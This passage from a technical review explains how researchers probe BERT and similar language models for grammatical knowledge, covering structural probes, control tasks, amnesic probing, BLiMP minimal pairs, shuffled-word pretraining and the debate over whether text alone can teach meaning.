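On average, information about parts of speech appeared in the earliest layers, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. Older language-processing systems ran these steps in much the same order. A second measure, based on how much weight a probe gives each layer, produced the same order. Grammatical information was mostly in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them.

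The order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. After identifying it as the thing "smoked", the probes relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Many cases need little context. Probes predicted 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly from the input vectors alone, and Tenney and colleagues attribute much of the gain in the early layers on other properties to shallow statistical shortcuts.

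### The structural probe

A probe that labels words or pairs of words does not show whether the vectors hold a sentence's whole grammatical tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for the whole tree using distances between words. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article explaining the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link from "was".

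The probe is a single matrix B that transforms the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of two words before measuring the squared distance between them:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B so that these squared distances match the distances in trees drawn by people as closely as possible. For example, if B maps "was" to (0, 0), "chef" to (1, 0) and "store" to (1, 1.73), the squared distance is 1 from "was" to "chef", 3 from "chef" to "store", and 1 + 3 = 4 from "was" to "store", as in the tree. For a new sentence, a program joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of links it gets right, ignoring their direction.

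| Vectors | Links correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None, each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's letter-based vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors after an untrained LSTM | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained LSTM is the important comparison because it has the same design as ELMo's first layer. BERT-large scores 22.7 points higher. The tree can also be represented in few dimensions. B maps the 1,024-dimensional vectors to a smaller space, and scores stopped rising once that space had 64 or 128 dimensions.

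Part of a probe's score comes from word meanings, however, because certain words usually depend on certain others. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* found that probes did worse on grammatical sentences made of nonsense words. On one probe GPT-2 fell behind a simple baseline, though BERT still beat the baseline by 20.4 points in one case.

### Has the probe learned the property itself?

A probe is a trained classifier. If the vectors preserve everything about a sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, and its accuracy then reveals little about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this with a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and the probe is trained to predict it. Because the tags are random, the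 probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large one memorises arbitrary tags almost as easily. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer was again slightly more accurate than its second on parts of speech, but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Any ranking of BERT's layers by probe accuracy needs the same caution.

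Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. A probe can therefore do best on the control by memorising a tag for each word, which is unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite. The control assumes that the vectors cannot help with random tags, but vectors that identify the word do help.

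Newer work still uses controls but designs them around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied probes to LLMs, where a probe might guess the answer from a vector's position in a chain of reasoning steps. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat this control, so position alone does not explain their results. The method would work equally well for encoders.

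### Removing a property

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the network may never use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use directly in *When BERT Forgets How to POS*. They trained a linear classifier to find a property in BERT's vectors and then removed the direction w that the classifier relied on:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

"Amnesic Probing" tests whether BERT uses a property when it predicts words by removing that property from its vectors. The method trains a linear classifier to find the property in a vector h, then removes the part of h that lies along the classifier's weight vector w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the new vector h′ is (0, 4), and anything the first number contained is gone. The researchers repeated this until no linear classifier could find the property, then had BERT fill in words from the altered vectors. Because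 any removal does damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations made its predictions much worse, but removing information about phrase boundaries made almost no difference, even though a probe could detect it. How easily a probe detects a property was therefore a poor guide to how much BERT depends on it. However, this method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove related information.

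### Choosing the grammatical sentence

Another approach needs no classifier. It uses *minimal pairs* of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable English, and tests whether the network gives that one the higher probability. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from templates written by linguists. GPT-2, a larger successor to GPT, was the best of the four models they tested.

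| Rule | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Words like "ever" | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Where a question word can come from | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |
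| All 12 groups of rules | | | 81.5 | 88.6 |

BERT does not assign a probability to a whole sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, instead hid one token at a time and added up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens:

PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | W without wₜ)

On the grammar benchmark BLiMP, BERT and RoBERTa models beat GPT-2 by up to 3.9 points overall, and by about ten on question words and words like "ever". BERT beat GPT-2 with less than half as much training text. Salazar and colleagues attribute the lead to the models' use of context on both sides of a word. Even with a 3.9-point lead, the models would still score a few points below an individual person.

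Hiding one token at a time can make a word too easy to guess if it is split into several tokens, as when "flight" is hidden in "flightless" but "less" stays visible. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that this inflates the scores of rare words, and that also hiding the word's later tokens changes results even on BLiMP.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template sentences as repetitive in structure and often implausible. The BLiMP paper acknowledges odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argues that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the difference between them still reflects grammar.

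### Having a rule and preferring it

Together, these tests support the second explanation of BERT's failures, that the network knows a good deal of grammar but often does not rely on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked how much pretraining text a model needs before it learns grammar and before it relies on it. As in the SuperGLUE experiments on the amount of pretraining text, their models were pretrained on amounts ranging from 1 million words to the roughly 30 billion used for RoBERTa-base.

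First they checked that each model could learn a grammatical rule when nothing else predicted the label. Then they fine-tuned it on data whose labels fit either of two rules. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "ing" and also contained "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of these features. "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has a main verb ending in "ing" but no "the", so its predicted label reveals which rule the model adopted. They made 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface ones, such as length or capital letters.

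Most models passed the first check, although two of the four grammatical rules required about 100 million words of training text. The models needed far more text before they preferred grammatical rules to surface ones. To measure this preference, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues replaced a small share of the training data with sentences that contradicted the surface rule and recorded when the models switched to the grammatical one.

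| Pretraining text | Contradicting examples needed for the switch |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words | partly switched with none |

Even RoBERTa-base often followed a surface rule when the data fit both that rule and a linguistic one, especially when the surface rule involved capital letters. This fits what Tu and colleagues found, that pretraining helps a network learn from the few MNLI pairs that break the rule that word overlap signals entailment.

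Besides differing in the amount of training text, the models trained on less text were often smaller, and RoBERTa-base's text came from more varied sources. No model was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the preference could first appear anywhere in that range. The template sentences are also far simpler than those in MNLI, where the right rule combines grammar, word meaning and facts about the world.

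### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested whether benchmark scores depend on grammar by pretraining RoBERTa-base models on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuning them on normal text. Earlier work had shuffled words only after pretraining. The scores below are dev-set accuracies. The PAWS paraphrase pairs are designed to depend on word order.

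| Pretraining | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled runs of up to four words | 83.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled single words | 82.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn at random from the whole corpus | 71.9 | 66.9 | 83.2 | 58.6 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 63.4 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| None | 65.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

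Shuffling individual words in the pretraining text lowered scores by 3.3 points on average. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked pretraining succeeds mostly by learning which words occur together, and that a network can learn what it needs about word order during fine-tuning. Filling sentences with words drawn at random from the whole corpus removes the information about which words occur together, and most of the benefit of pretraining is lost.

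A drop of 3.3 points is small beside the roughly 20 points that pretraining adds on MNLI. But the drop on MNLI alone is 3.5 points, which is about the gap between BERT-large and RoBERTa-large and increases the number of errors by a quarter.

Results from the same models show that a trained probe can miss a large loss of grammatical knowledge. A parsing probe scored 80.4 on the normal model and 78.0 on the one trained on shuffled runs of up to four words. Sinha and colleagues also ran a test that needed no further training, in which they hid a verb and compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms. Accuracy was 91.2% for the normal model, 66.9% for the model trained on shuffled runs, and 59.0% for the one trained on shuffled single words. Guessing gives 50%.

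Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffling had left traces of the original order. With 10,000 training examples, a linear classifier on the shuffled model's frozen vectors correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 71.8% of the time, against 80.4% for the normal model and 50.2% for the one without position vectors. One reason is that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled words before splitting them into tokens, so pieces of a word, such as "flight" and "less", always stayed side by side. The models could learn from these pieces which positions are adjacent. Some words in short sentences also stay next to their original neighbours by chance.

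The shuffled model lost more on harder tasks. It lost an average of under two points on two SuperGLUE tasks, but 8.1 points on six other tasks, including the pronoun tests. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", only word order shows who did the explaining. Two of the tasks with the largest gaps, WinoGrande and ReCoRD, use datasets that were filtered to remove items solvable from superficial cues. Shuffled pretraining therefore does little harm on GLUE partly because GLUE's tasks depend less on word order.

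Word order also matters little on many tasks because it is often predictable. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to guess the order of shuffled words, and on GLUE the guessed order worked nearly as well as the real one. Sinha and colleagues had anticipated this argument, writing that grammar concerns the order a sentence actually has, not the most likely one. A system that always restores "the dog bit the man" will be right almost every time, but it will be wrong whenever the original sentence was "the man bit the dog".

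### Can text alone teach meaning?

All this evidence concerns how words relate to one another. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model could learn any number of these relations without learning meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Raw text contains only the expressions, so a system trained on text alone has no way to learn what speakers intend to convey with them.

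Their thought experiment has two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually cuts in and answers in one person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other person, attacked by a bear and holding some sticks, asks how to build a weapon. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller accept that text paired with other data, such as images, could teach meaning to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend.

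Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the definition in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*. They hold that much of meaning is *conceptual role*, the way one concept relates to others. On that view, settling the question requires examining the relations among a model's internal states, as probing does, and not only its training data. For example, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* that the relations among colour words in text-trained models, including BERT, partly match the relations among the colours as people see them.

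The colour result shows the limits of the reply, because a network could place "red" nearer to "orange" than to "blue" without being able to pick out a red object. Those who think meaning requires that ability will not be persuaded by the match, while those who think meaning lies in such relations will count it as a partial success.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) instead accepted the definition and studied what can be learned from text that asserts that two expressions are equal, as when a program checks that 2 + 3 equals 5. They proved that such assertions are enough to reproduce the meanings of a language in which every expression has the same value everywhere. When values depend on context, as they do in human languages, the task can become impossible for any program. This answers the strongest version of Bender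 and Koller's claim but leaves much of it unrefuted for English.

Bender and Koller also gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, and its answers were useless. Current LLMs handle such requests well, which is evidence against the practical prediction that a system trained on text would fail at them. But these models are also trained with human feedback, and many are trained on images, so their success is not a clean test of what text alone can teach.
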